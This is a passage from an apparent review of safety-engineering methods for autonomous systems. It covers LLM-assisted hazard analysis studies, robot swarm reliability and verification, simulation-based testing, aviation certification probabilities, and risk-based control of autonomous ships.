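| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Two earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite found that about half of a model's output, or less, was correct. But the near-perfect score for scenarios is misleading. The researchers had given the model some hazards that the handbook uses for other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the system under analysis was an aircraft's brakes. If those 22 are not counted as useful, the score falls to 27 of 50, or 54%. The raters may have judged whether each scenario was plausible rather than whether it helped the analysis.

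Raeisdanaei and colleagues did not compare the output with a human team's analysis of the same brakes, so the ratings do not show whether the model found any hazards that a team would have missed. They acknowledge that the handbook may also have been in the model's training data. The number of scenarios is even less informative here than the number of results in a HAZOP, because the researchers asked for 50 and could have asked for 500.

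The model was more convincing as a checker. When the researchers asked which hazards could lead to which losses, its answers included some links that the handbook had omitted, such as the one between exposing a non-patient to radiation and physically injuring them. A person can quickly confirm an omission like this.

Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, tested more directly whether language models contribute hazards or only text. A user chooses an outcome, such as damage to the aircraft. The model then lists contributing factors, such as icing and poor communication, and writes a story that connects them. The researchers measured how closely the results resembled real incident reports they had set aside.

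The best model's lists of factors were about as realistic as those from older search algorithms that use no language model. The model's main addition was the story, which is useful because the same factors can fit several different accidents. In a second version, a search algorithm chose the factors and the model wrote only the story, which made the stories' realism scores much more consistent. But resemblance to past incidents is a poor measure of whether a tool finds new hazards, because a scenario unlike any earlier report would score badly even if it described an accident that later happened.

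The evidence that models add findings is better in computer security, where testers try to break into a system to expose its weaknesses. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compares 40 testers in 20 matched pairs, with and without access to a language model. Those with a model averaged 15.3 findings and the others 5.6. As a group, the testers with a model made 104 different findings, including 58 that the other group did not make. The group without a model made 62, including 16 that the first group did not make, and 11 of those 16 were of high or critical severity.

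Testers therefore found more weaknesses with the models, but the unaided work was not redundant. Individual skill also mattered a great deal. The highest score, 158, came from someone working without a model, in a group that averaged about 27. A similar experiment with hazard analysts would be valuable but harder to score, because testers can often prove that a weakness is real by exploiting it, while analysts may be studying a machine that hasn't been built yet.

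Analysis tools that use language models can also introduce problems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools. The hazards it identifies include a report issued with unresolved errors and a system description altered to steer the analysis.

### A test with known answers

Leveson described three ways to evaluate a hazard analysis method. Researchers can compare its predictions with what later happens in operation, check which causes of real incidents it could have found, or run several methods on the same system. Leveson chose the last because the data for the other two were not available. A study that combined all three could settle much of the argument over which method finds more hazards.

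Researchers would choose several systems with long and detailed incident records, and give professional teams only the documents that existed before each system entered service. Each team would work for a fixed number of hours. Some teams would have no prescribed method, to show how much a method adds to experience, and the rest would each use one method. Each method would need many teams, or one exceptional team could make its method look better than it is. Judges who did not know which method a team had used would then match its findings to the later incidents and count the duplicate or irrelevant findings.

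The overlap between teams would help estimate how many hazards they had all missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards in the delivery robot and another finds 15, with ten in common. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards, there are about 30, of which the two teams together have found 25. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimated total will usually be too low, because a hazard that is obvious to one team is often obvious to the other, but it gives some idea of coverage, which a count like 113 does not.

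Famous accidents would be unsuitable because the teams would recognise them. Language models have probably been trained on reports of less famous ones too, so a fair test of a model would need incidents that happened after its training ended.

The choice of systems could also favour one method. If the original engineers used FMEA, they probably removed many of the hazards it reveals, so later incidents would come disproportionately from hazards it misses. This would make FMEA look less effective than it is. The researchers would therefore need systems whose original engineers had used a range of methods.

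## Whether a model can reveal behaviour nobody designed

Safety engineers disagree about whether analysts can deduce behaviour nobody designed from a description of a system's parts or have to run the parts together and watch. An analyst can work out from the design of one delivery robot that a late "go" is dangerous. But Downes and Chung didn't discover that two aircraft could end up flying side by side until they simulated both, because neither aircraft's rules include it.

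Robot swarms are a hard test of whether a model can reveal behaviour nobody designed. In a *swarm*, many simple robots each react to what they sense nearby. No controller directs the group, and no robot's program contains the behaviour the designers want from the group.

### Engineering without a controller

In *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (2005), Winfield, Harper and Nembrini proposed combining swarm research with the engineering of safety-critical systems. They concluded that some of the tools for making a swarm dependable existed but many did not.

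*Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* argues that swarms should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex systems. Because the group's behaviour has no hardware or code of its own, the paper reasons, a design error at the level of the group can only be an error in the specification of what the group should do. This overlooks the possibility that the robots' rules together produce behaviour other than what was specified, even when the specification is sound and every robot follows its rules correctly. A model of a swarm therefore has to check whether the robots' rules produce the specified group behaviour.

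### A broken motor is worse than a dead robot

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, applied FMEA to a swarm that finds an object and surrounds it, as marine robots might do to contain an oil spill. Each robot broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbours by short-range radio. A robot turns round if it loses contact with a neighbour that few of its other neighbours can still reach. A robot that senses the object turns round whenever it loses contact with any neighbour. This difference is enough to draw the whole group to the object and around it.

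Winfield and Nembrini considered six faults in a robot and their effects on five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious effect. All six serious cases involved a robot that could not move but whose radio still worked. The other robots stay in contact with it, so it holds the group back. A robot that loses all power is the least harmful, because the others treat it as an obstacle and go round it.

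Suppose ten delivery robots cross a road as a convoy under a similar rule. If one loses all power in the lane, the others drive past it. If only its wheels fail, the rule keeps the others near it, in the traffic.

Anchoring is good evidence for deduction, since Winfield and Nembrini found it mainly by following the robots' rules. But they looked only at faults inside robots, so their table has no row for a group that misbehaves when every robot is working. The table also doesn't show how much anchoring matters. In some of their simulations the group pulled free, which they left for further study.

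### Reliability falls as the swarm grows

Bjerknes and Winfield measured the effect in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using ten small robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. A single robot could not sense the beacon's direction, and the group needed at least five robots to head for it. They made robots fail and timed how long the rest took to leave them behind.

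| Failure | Average time to break free |
|---|---|
| None (time to move past one robot's position) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors failed | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors failed | 1,279 seconds, but four of the ten runs never reached the beacon |

They then estimated how reliable a larger swarm would be. Their model assumes that the swarm works as long as at least *k* of its *N* robots do. If a robot runs for an average of *M* hours before failing, it is still working after *t* hours with probability *p* = exp(−*t*/*M*), and the reliability of the swarm is

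*R* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *N*,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*.

For *t*, Bjerknes and Winfield used the time the swarm needs to escape from a robot with failed motors. The swarm's width grows with √*N* and its speed falls with √*N*, so the escape time grows in proportion to *N*. Ten robots took 879 seconds, which gives 87.9 seconds per robot. They set *k* at 90% of *N*, because ten robots always recovered from one such failure but often not from two. They took *M* to be eight hours, from a study of other robots. The formula then gives these results:

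| Robots | Time to escape | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 88 minutes | 6 | 0.11 |

A swarm twice as large has twice as many robots that can fail and takes twice as long to escape, so about four times as many fail during an escape. But it tolerates only twice as many failures. If the robots lasted three times as long, 24 hours on average, reliability would be about 0.9 with 70 robots instead of 20.

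The exact figures are uncertain because every trial used ten robots, which makes the results for larger swarms extrapolations, and because the model treats every failure as the worst kind. Bjerknes and Winfield admit that the 90% rule may not hold for larger swarms. But the measured delays are enough to refute the common assumption that swarms are robust by default, since that takes only one counterexample. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) still cites the danger of partly failed robots as a reason for swarms to deal with faults actively.

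### From one robot's rules to the group

Winfield, Sa and colleagues, in *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, tried to prove how the group would behave from the rules each robot follows. *Temporal logic* adds terms such as "at the next moment", "at some future moment" and "at all future moments" to ordinary logic. Engineers write each robot's rules in this notation, combine them, state what the group should do, and use a program to try to prove that the rules imply it.

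One property was that every robot has another within radio range again and again. A stronger one was that, from some point on, every robot always has at least *k* others in range. Winfield and colleagues point out that even this is too weak to keep the swarm together. If *k* is 3, a swarm of 12 could split into three groups of four that never meet again.

To simplify the proof, the model places the robots on a grid, moves them one at a time and leaves out obstacle avoidance. Two robots can occupy the same square, so the model cannot be used to study collisions. Early trials showed that a theorem prover could handle such proofs, though slowly.

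Dixon, Winfield and Fisher (2011) applied model checking to swarms. In *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019) studied simple robots and small groups of autonomous boats, checking each machine's design first and then the combined specifications.

Checking a swarm of one size doesn't show how swarms of other sizes will behave. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* describes a way to find whether there is a threshold number of robots above which a behaviour appears, like the threshold of five that Bjerknes and Winfield found by experiment. Lomuscio and Pirovano note that for robots with probabilistic rules and an unknown swarm size, the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case, but they offer a procedure that answers some cases.

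A proof or a model check can only test properties that someone has specified. Engineers who run a simulation can notice behaviour they did not think to ask about, if they look at the right part of the output. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, simulated a military *system of systems*, a set of machines that work together but can each operate independently. They used machine learning to extract possible causes of accidents from the simulation.

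This help is necessary because a large study can produce millions of logs, each with tens of thousands of entries. But a learned pattern may be a coincidence or have a hidden cause. If accidents tend to follow slow radio messages, for example, heavy traffic may be causing both. An engineer can test this by changing the message delay while keeping the traffic the same.

Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015) combine the two approaches in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*. They run a simulation repeatedly, check whether each run satisfies a stated property, and estimate the probability that the group will satisfy it. This avoids searching every state, but estimating the probability of rare events takes many runs. If *n* independent runs contain no accident, the engineer can be 95% confident that the probability of an accident per run is below about 3/*n*. This limit is about 0.3%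 after a thousand accident-free runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million runs.

Each run also has to end, and Herd, Miles and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Quantitative analysis of multi-agent systems through statistical verification of simulation traces* that this restricts which properties they can check. For example, a ten-minute run cannot show that a scattered swarm will always reunite eventually.

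### Haulers and loaders in a quarry

Fleets of larger machines usually have a central controller, but hazards can still arise between their members. In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat studied a quarry where driverless haulers carry rock between crushers and work alongside excavators and wheel loaders. They applied HAZOP guidewords to the messages between machines as well as to parts such as cameras. For example, the guideword LATE covers a loader's position arriving late, so that the hauler may come too close to another machine. OTHER THAN covers a mission reaching the wrong hauler.

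The researchers then used the HAZOP results to draw fault trees for human injury, damage and failed missions. They concluded that all of these come from failed communication or failed components. That conclusion is partly a result of the method, since most boxes in the trees are failures. One box is "deadlock", for example, but the tree doesn't show which sequence of correct messages could leave two machines waiting for each other.

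Ul Muram and colleagues describe the exchanges between machines as emergent behaviour. By that definition, any method that lists messages covers emergence, even though designers deliberately specified those messages. The HAZOP is useful for tracing how one machine's error reaches another, but some of its remedies don't fit the cause. For example, the remedy listed for a wrong mission ordered by a person or another machine is an efficient network protocol, which would still deliver the wrong order.

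### One command at a time

In University of York guidance related to Hawkins's, Baumgart and Punnekkat test STPA on a similar quarry. They analyse how a worker takes remote control of one hauler. The worker sends a request to the fleet's control system, which may approve it and tell the hauler to obey the remote control instead. They found 15 unsafe control actions in a first session. In one, the system approves a transfer nobody requested, and the hauler may move with no controller connected to it.

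They nevertheless call STPA "essentially suitable to static monolithic systems" because analysts examine one command at a time and so cannot find hazards from combinations of commands, cascading failures or changes of state.

STPA analysts can include another machine's state or command in the context of an unsafe control action, and they also look for controllers' false beliefs. They could therefore describe a case in which the fleet system treats a hauler as the worker's responsibility while the worker assumes the fleet system is still responsible for it, so calling this "impossible" is too strong.

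But describing that situation does not show whether the machines can get into it. Every message may be correct when sent, and the problem may come only from the order in which messages arrive. STPA has no step for checking the possible orders. Baumgart and colleagues therefore added Petri nets, which can help analysts find deadlocks, machines with inconsistent information and safe states that the system cannot reach.

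Ireland, Innes and colleagues (2023) also extend STPA with formal models and simulation in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, to find accidents that come from false assumptions about the surroundings. They have so far tried the approach on a car's door locks. Other researchers have adapted STPA to coordination between drone swarms and their operators. These extensions answer much of the objection, but only by adding the dynamic models that STPA lacks.

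### Limits for the whole group

Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023) write in *AERoS* that existing international standards for robots cover individual machines but not hazards that arise from a group. They took a process for assuring machine learning and adapted it to swarms. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, modelling the emergent behaviour, verifying the model and deploying it.

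Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. Some requirements apply to each robot, such as moving at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. Others apply to the swarm, such as a limit on the share of robots standing still outside the delivery area.

Engineers can set a limit on the whole group without predicting what might cause the group to exceed it. For example, a limit on stationary vehicles would detect anchoring, a deadlock or the robotaxi stoppage in San Francisco. But someone still has to think of the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. The cloakroom engineers know that robots must not block the fire exit, so they can measure how often the robots get near it.

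In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this example with a formal model, two simulators and real robots. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a more realistic one, each lasting 200 seconds. The formal model counts how many robots are searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding something, without tracking each robot separately. For five robots with six possible states each, this reduces 7,776 joint states to 252 sets of counts.

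The researchers used the simulation results to set the formal model's probabilities. This keeps the models consistent, but the model checker then works partly from observed behaviour and not only from the robots' rules. They averaged the data over all trials, which can hide a rare trial in which several robots crowd the exit. The simple simulator removes each coat carrier on delivery, while the realistic one leaves it on the floor, so only the ten realistic trials could reveal a traffic jam around delivered carriers.

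One requirement does not scale down well to small swarms. It allows fewer than 10% of the robots to stand still outside the delivery area for more than ten seconds. In a swarm of 100, nine robots can do this, but in a swarm of five, a single robot standing still for that long breaks the rule.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports that only 8% of 330 recent papers on swarms and groups of robots included outdoor experiments, and only 1% tested more than three drones. It adds 140 outdoor test flights. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* proposes ten questions for designers, because researchers have paid little attention to assessing swarm safety systematically.

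### Searching for the likeliest accident

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful cases. In *adaptive stress testing*, a second program chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other traffic, and learns by trial and error to find the most probable sequence of them that causes an accident. Typically, each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability to the program's score, and a run without an accident receives a large penalty.

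In the small road model, each second a pedestrian arrives at a free far kerb with probability 0.01 and leaves an occupied one with probability 0.5. If a pedestrian arrives in the third second and stays for one more, the robot is in the lane when the car comes. This sequence has probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.0049. A pedestrian who arrives in the first second and stays for three more has the same effect, but the probability is only about 0.0013. The search should therefore select the late arrival.

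*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships. It describes the best-known earlier use, in which Lee and colleagues searched for the most likely mid-air collisions involving aircraft with a prototype avoidance system. The method treats the system under test as a black box, so engineers can test a supplier's software without seeing the code.

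Industry now uses related searches. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes simulation as the de facto way to test automated driving. According to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), researchers and the car supplier DENSO have used the open-source search tool OpenSBT to test automatic emergency braking in two simulators. Other work with the tool compares several simulators to reduce the risk that an accident occurs in only one of them.

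These searches depend on choices engineers make beforehand. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that users generally choose which features of a scenario can vary, without drawing directly on crash records. Language models can suggest more scenarios, but the simulator must be able to represent them. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), a language model proposed testing a rescue drone in a scenario where a drowning person drifts in a river, but common drone simulators could not simulate the person's movement.

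The engineers also define what counts as an accident, so a search for collisions would miss two aircraft flying side by side at a safe distance.

### What "emergent" would have to mean

Herd and colleagues wrote in 2015 that emergent phenomena are by definition irreducible to the properties of their parts. If that meant that even the parts and their interactions together could not explain these phenomena, no simulation built only from parts and interactions could produce them, and Herd and colleagues' own method would be useless. It is more practical to define emergent behaviour as behaviour written into no single part, the weaker definition that fitted the Warsaw accident. Defining it as surprising behaviour works less well, because what counts as surprising depends on the observer.

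Even the weaker definition needs a more specific form before anyone can test what each approach claims to reveal.

| Approach | What "emergent" would have to mean | What would count against the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Competing behaviours | Two modules together cause a hazard that neither causes alone | The hazard needs a third module or another machine |
| System dynamics | A feedback loop pushes a quantity past a tipping point | The real quantity falls when the model predicts growth |
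| STPA | Commands that are each safe alone break a safety constraint together | The accident involves a combination missing from the analysis |
| Formal verification | A group has a property that one machine or a smaller group lacks | A real group of the same size behaves differently |
| Agent-based simulation | Runs produce a hazard that analysts did not predict from the rules | Real machines with the same rules never produce it |

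A test is fair only if the analysts write down their predictions before anyone runs the machines together. Anchoring nearly meets this standard. Winfield and Nembrini described it in 2005 from the robots' rules and some simulation, and Bjerknes and Winfield later measured it in physical robots with a related set of rules. Entrainment meets only half the standard, because Downes and Chung saw it in a simulation but did not look for it in flight.

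## Whether a behavioural model can count as evidence of safety

Downes and Chung's simulation showed that two aircraft can obey every rule and still pass too close. A certification authority deciding whether to let the unmanned aircraft fly would also want to know how often this would happen and why it should trust the model. Some engineers think a hazard model must produce probabilities, because aviation rules set limits as probabilities. Others consider such numbers worthless for software. Engineers also disagree about how much a mathematical proof can establish about a machine in the real world.

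### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known limit is one in a billion per flying hour for each failure that could destroy an aircraft. Harper reports how the European aviation authorities derived it in their guidance for large aircraft:

1. Large aircraft have about one fatal accident per million flying hours.
2. About a tenth of these accidents come from failures of the aircraft's systems.
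3. A new type of aircraft has perhaps 100 possible system failures that could each cause such an accident.

Each of the 100 failure conditions may therefore occur at most

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ times per flying hour.

If an aircraft meets this limit, its systems should cause no more fatal accidents than the systems of aircraft already in service. The number 100 is an assumption, so the limit is a convention rather than a measured value.

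Harper objects that the second step assumes a pilot handles everything outside the aircraft, and so leaves severe weather and human error in the other 90%. But an automatic system that generates its own commands can make mistakes that once only a pilot or air traffic controller could make. Harper adds that if nobody can certify an intelligent system, this raises awkward questions about the autopilots already in use.

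Without a pilot, the machine takes over responsibility for much of the other 90% of accidents, so its allowance could rise towards one accident per million hours, ten times the old figure. But engineers would have to divide that allowance among the equipment failures and all the situations that pilots used to handle, and nobody has a complete list of those situations. If there were 1,000 conditions in total, the limit for each would again be one per billion hours, and it would fall to one per ten billion if there were 10,000.

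Harper also doubted that an autonomous aircraft could achieve such a figure, because its surroundings can put it in danger even after a reasonable decision. Harper suggested estimating how often disturbances exceed what the machine can tolerate, and not trying to reduce internal failures below about a tenth of that rate. Suppose that traffic and pedestrians trap the delivery robot in the road once in 10,000 crossings. Reducing its internal faults from one in 100,000 crossings to one in a million would lower the total risk by only 8%.

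### Three billion hours without a failure

Could engineers simply fly the aircraft until they were sure? If a failure has probability *p* in each hour, the chance of *n* hours without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*pn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, they need enough hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

*n* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

This is the same rule of three that limits what accident-free simulation runs can show.

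| Limit per flying hour | What it covers | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | All fatal accidents | 3 million | 125 days |
| One in ten million | Accidents due to systems | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion | One failure condition | 3 billion | 342 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A significant change to the software would restart the count.

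Testing is more practical for the delivery robot. To show that it has at most one collision per million crossings, its operator needs three million crossings without a collision. A fleet of 300 robots, each crossing 20 roads a day, would complete them in 500 days.

A model can shorten the test by linking a rare event to a more common one. Suppose a model predicts that one in every 100 robots caught in a lane without enough time is hit by a car. The limit then becomes one such hazard per 10,000 crossings, and the operator could show that the fleet meets this limit with 30,000 crossings free of the hazard, which would take five days. But the ratio depends on how drivers brake. If the true ratio is one in ten, the robot may have ten times as many collisions as the operator believes, so the shorter test is only useful if someone has also tested the model.

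### Proofs and theories

Harper argues that a proof cannot replace such a test. In Harper's terms, *design science* covers how engineers describe a system and turn the description into a working product, while *natural science* covers how the product behaves in the world. A proof that a program matches its specification belongs to design science, and it remains valid unless someone changes either one. A theory about what drivers and pedestrians do belongs to natural science. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Harper holds that such a theory can only survive attempts to refute it, and that a later test may still refute it.

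Theories of behaviour can still be useful despite this. Airliners' flight control software still relies on Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's theory is more complete. Harper warned engineers not to reject a good theory of behaviour just because it lacks the kind of proof they expect of software. Harper also thought safety engineers had neglected the question of how many serious attempts at refutation a theory should survive before they rely on it, and wanted them to discuss it. As a crude indication of this neglect, Harper noted that a paper on TCAS by Leveson and colleagues devoted about 20 pages to its specification language and five to how collision avoidance works.

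Supporters of formal methods can reply that they only prove that no accident can happen if certain assumptions hold, and that those assumptions are much easier to test than the whole system. For example, the proof for ACAS X assumes that pilots respond within a certain time and accelerate at no less than a quarter of gravity. Researchers can measure both in a flight simulator without waiting for a near collision. The proof then covers infinitely many flight paths, including rare ones that no test would reach. A machine can also monitor some of the assumptions while it operates and switch to a more cautious mode if one fails.

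This is a good reply, but it works better for aircraft than for a delivery robot crossing a road. Engineers might prove that the robot always clears the road in time, provided that its wheels maintain 1.5 metres per second, no car is within 70 metres or driving faster than 50 kilometres per hour when it sets off, and the far kerb stays free. They can test the wheels thoroughly, and the robot can check the cars before it leaves. But it can't check in advance whether a pedestrian will step onto the far kerb three seconds later, and by then it may have no cautious mode to switch to. The proof would also succeed even though its assumptions leave out cars coming from a side street.

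Formal methods therefore reduce how much engineers have to test, sometimes greatly. Harper's distinction still holds, because engineers need observations to check the assumptions and to discover the ones they never wrote down.

Some engineers combine formal logic and statistics to test whether a machine meets its requirements. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) describes a method in which engineers write a ship's requirements in temporal logic, and a program scores how well each simulated voyage satisfies them. If a ship must stay at least 500 metres from others, passing at 620 metres might score +120 and passing at 450 metres −50. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating values between measured points, then predicts the scores of untested situations and how uncertain each prediction is. Engineers can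 use this uncertainty to decide what to simulate next. Because the scores describe simulated ships, engineers also need to test the simulator against real ones.

### Whether a design error has a probability

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing many valves. Unlike a valve, software does not wear out. Its design errors are present from the start and normally produce the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return.

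This is one reason to distrust the usual *risk matrix*, a table in which engineers rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson argues that likelihood is impossible to predict accurately. Records of past accidents mostly describe systems with less software and older technology, and companies usually build a new system because the existing ones are no longer good enough. Even if a system's design stays the same, its use or surroundings may change.

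The conditions that trigger an error occur with some frequency. Suppose the delivery robot starts late whenever someone walks past during its obstacle check. Someone walks past in one crossing in 50, and in one in 20 of those cases the delay leaves the robot too little time to cross. The error then endangers the robot once in 1,000 crossings. If the company moves the robot to a street outside a school, where someone walks past in one crossing in five, the figure rises to one in 100.

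So the error does have a probability, but only for a particular street. Leveson's point about changing surroundings is therefore stronger than the general claim that nobody can predict likelihood. Engineers can also calculate the probability only for errors they know about, which they would usually fix, so the calculation leaves out the undiscovered errors that matter most for certification.

In aviation, engineers calculate probabilities for equipment failures, but for errors in software and design the authorities instead require a level of care in development. The strictest, level A, applies if an error could be catastrophic, but even then no one has to show that the program produces fewer than a certain number of errors per flying hour.

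In *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) examined two methods that do without probabilities, STAMP (with its STPA analysis) and FRAM. They found that both can reduce the potential for surprises by improving people's understanding of a system, but that analysts need other approaches as well to support decisions about risk adequately. The researchers who applied STPA to electric air taxis, for example, relied partly on experts' estimates of likelihood to decide which unsafe control actions to examine first.

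Even Leveson's group has looked for a way to rank risks. *A System Theoretic Approach* (2021), an MIT thesis she supervised, proposes a risk matrix for American military projects that replaces probability with the effectiveness of mitigations. For the delivery robot, engineers would assess how well a fresh measurement of the gap prevents a late start, rather than how often late starts occur.

The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned a similar method for autonomous ships, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* that the tool rates each scenario by its worst outcome, the effectiveness of the mitigations and the ship's exposure to conditions that make the scenario possible. It does not focus on the probability of systematic failures, which come from design errors.

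These methods have the advantage of focusing on things that designers can influence and test. But engineers who use them are still estimating likelihood, in smaller pieces and with less appearance of precision. To assess exposure, they have to predict how often something will happen, and to assess a mitigation, they have to predict whether it will work in future conditions.

### A ship that consults its own risk model

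In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues combine STPA with probabilities. They use an STPA to decide what to include in a Bayesian network, which the ship would use while sailing to detect rising risk and switch to a safer course or speed, as a crew would. Downes and Chung had also linked STPA with probabilities, but to diagnose flaws in a simulated aircraft.

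The example is an unmanned ship that follows a planned route and changes it to avoid obstacles, while a supervisor watches from the shore. Each result of the STPA becomes a layer of the network.

| Result of the STPA | Layer of the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | End node | The ship does not keep a safe distance from an obstacle |
| Unsafe control action | Node below the end node | The guidance system changes to a route that passes too close |
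| Scenario | Main risk factor | The ship mistakes an iceberg for a cargo ship and expects it to give way |
| Cause of the scenario | Input | Poor visibility, or an unreliable classification system |

The analysts then check whether one scenario acts through another. Mistaking an iceberg for a ship is dangerous because the system then mispredicts how the obstacle will move, so they link the classification node to the prediction node instead of directly to the unsafe action. For this one unsafe action, they found seven scenarios and 17 different inputs, including traffic density, weather and the ship's own speed. Sensors can update some of these inputs during the voyage, while others need past data or expert judgement.

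The method makes the network's structure easy to check, since a reviewer can trace each link to a step of the STPA. Assigning the probabilities is much harder. The node for predicting an obstacle's movements depends on six inputs and two other risk factors. With the states Utne and colleagues suggest, these have 8,748 combinations, and each needs its own set of probabilities. Utne and colleagues left this work for later, along with sensitivity analysis and validation. A complete model would also need a similar network for every other unsafe control action.

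A network can also omit something the STPA found. The suggested obstacle types are cargo ships, offshore structures, fishing boats, passenger ships, yachts and stationary objects. A drifting iceberg fits none of them well, although the analysts used one as their example of mistaken identity. If the network classifies it as a stationary object, the calculated risk will be wrong even if every probability in the table is right.

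Later versions did control a ship, at least in tests. In *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (Johansen and Utne, 2022), the controller chooses the ship's speed, machinery and control mode based on both risk and cost. In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) added electronic charts and used temporal logic and Gaussian processes to check the controller against safety and performance requirements. On two coastal routes, the controller chose speeds and manoeuvres similar to those in data from a conventional crewed ship.

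The comparison is encouraging evidence about ordinary sailing, but it gives little evidence about rare dangers, because a crew and a controller could behave alike on two routine voyages and very differently when an unlit boat appears. It also can't show that the network's probabilities are correct, since many different sets of probabilities could lead to the same speed.

An error that makes every probability ten times too low does not change the ship's choice if the ship only compares risks, but it can if the ship weighs risk against cost. With a controller of the second kind, the delivery robot would weigh the risk of a $1 million collision against the $2 cost of waiting for the next gap.

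| | Estimated chance of collision | Estimated total cost | Total cost if the true chance is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | One in a million | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Wait | One in ten million | $2.10 | $3.00 |

A controller that trades risk for money needs probabilities of roughly the right size, or the robot may go when it should wait. Certifiers would also require this, and it is the hardest requirement to meet.

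The most recent trials show that the choice of risk measure can also affect the path a vessel plans. Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, tested an unmanned surface vessel in simulation and in the Trondheimsfjord as it followed an underwater vehicle. They compared three measures: expected economic loss, the risk to an individual, and the probability of a hazardous event.

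If one route has four hazardous events per 100,000 trips, each costing $1,000, and another has one per 100,000 trips, costing $10,000, the second route has the lower probability of a hazardous event but the higher expected loss, at 10 cents a trip against 4. Choosing between them requires deciding what the operator should protect, and that decision can't come from the network.

Other researchers use the same methods differently. *A risk assessment of an autonomous navigation system* (2025) combines STPA with a Bayesian network to help designers compare safety measures while the navigation system is still in development. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) describes how to convert a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical optimisation problem for the ship to solve. *Towards an online risk model for autonomous marine systems (AMS)* (2022) proposes criteria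 for judging whether an online risk model is valid and effective, using an underwater vehicle operating beneath ice as the example.

### What certifiers accept

In 2000, Harper advised engineers whose customers wanted artificial intelligence in a safety-critical system to design the system without it. If the customer refused, the engineer should isolate the AI behind conventional safeguards, or withdraw from the project if that was impossible. Certifiers and regulators now have several ways to approve autonomous machines, most of which don't depend on a single probability.

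Aviation has stayed closest to the old approach. In December 2023, SAE issued ARP4761A, its revised guideline for assessing the safety of civil aircraft, which includes model-based safety analysis among its methods. Engineers can therefore support an application with failure effects that a program derived from a model, but they need to justify the model. The limit for a catastrophic failure condition remains one in a billion per flight hour, and Harper's objection about the missing pilot still applies to a generated fault tree.

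ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards in cars that arise even though nothing has failed. It calls the situations that expose a weakness *triggering conditions*. Engineers already know about some of these, such as low sun that blinds a camera. They are supposed to find as many others as they can, remove the danger or restrict where the car may drive, and then argue that the remaining unknown conditions are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm.

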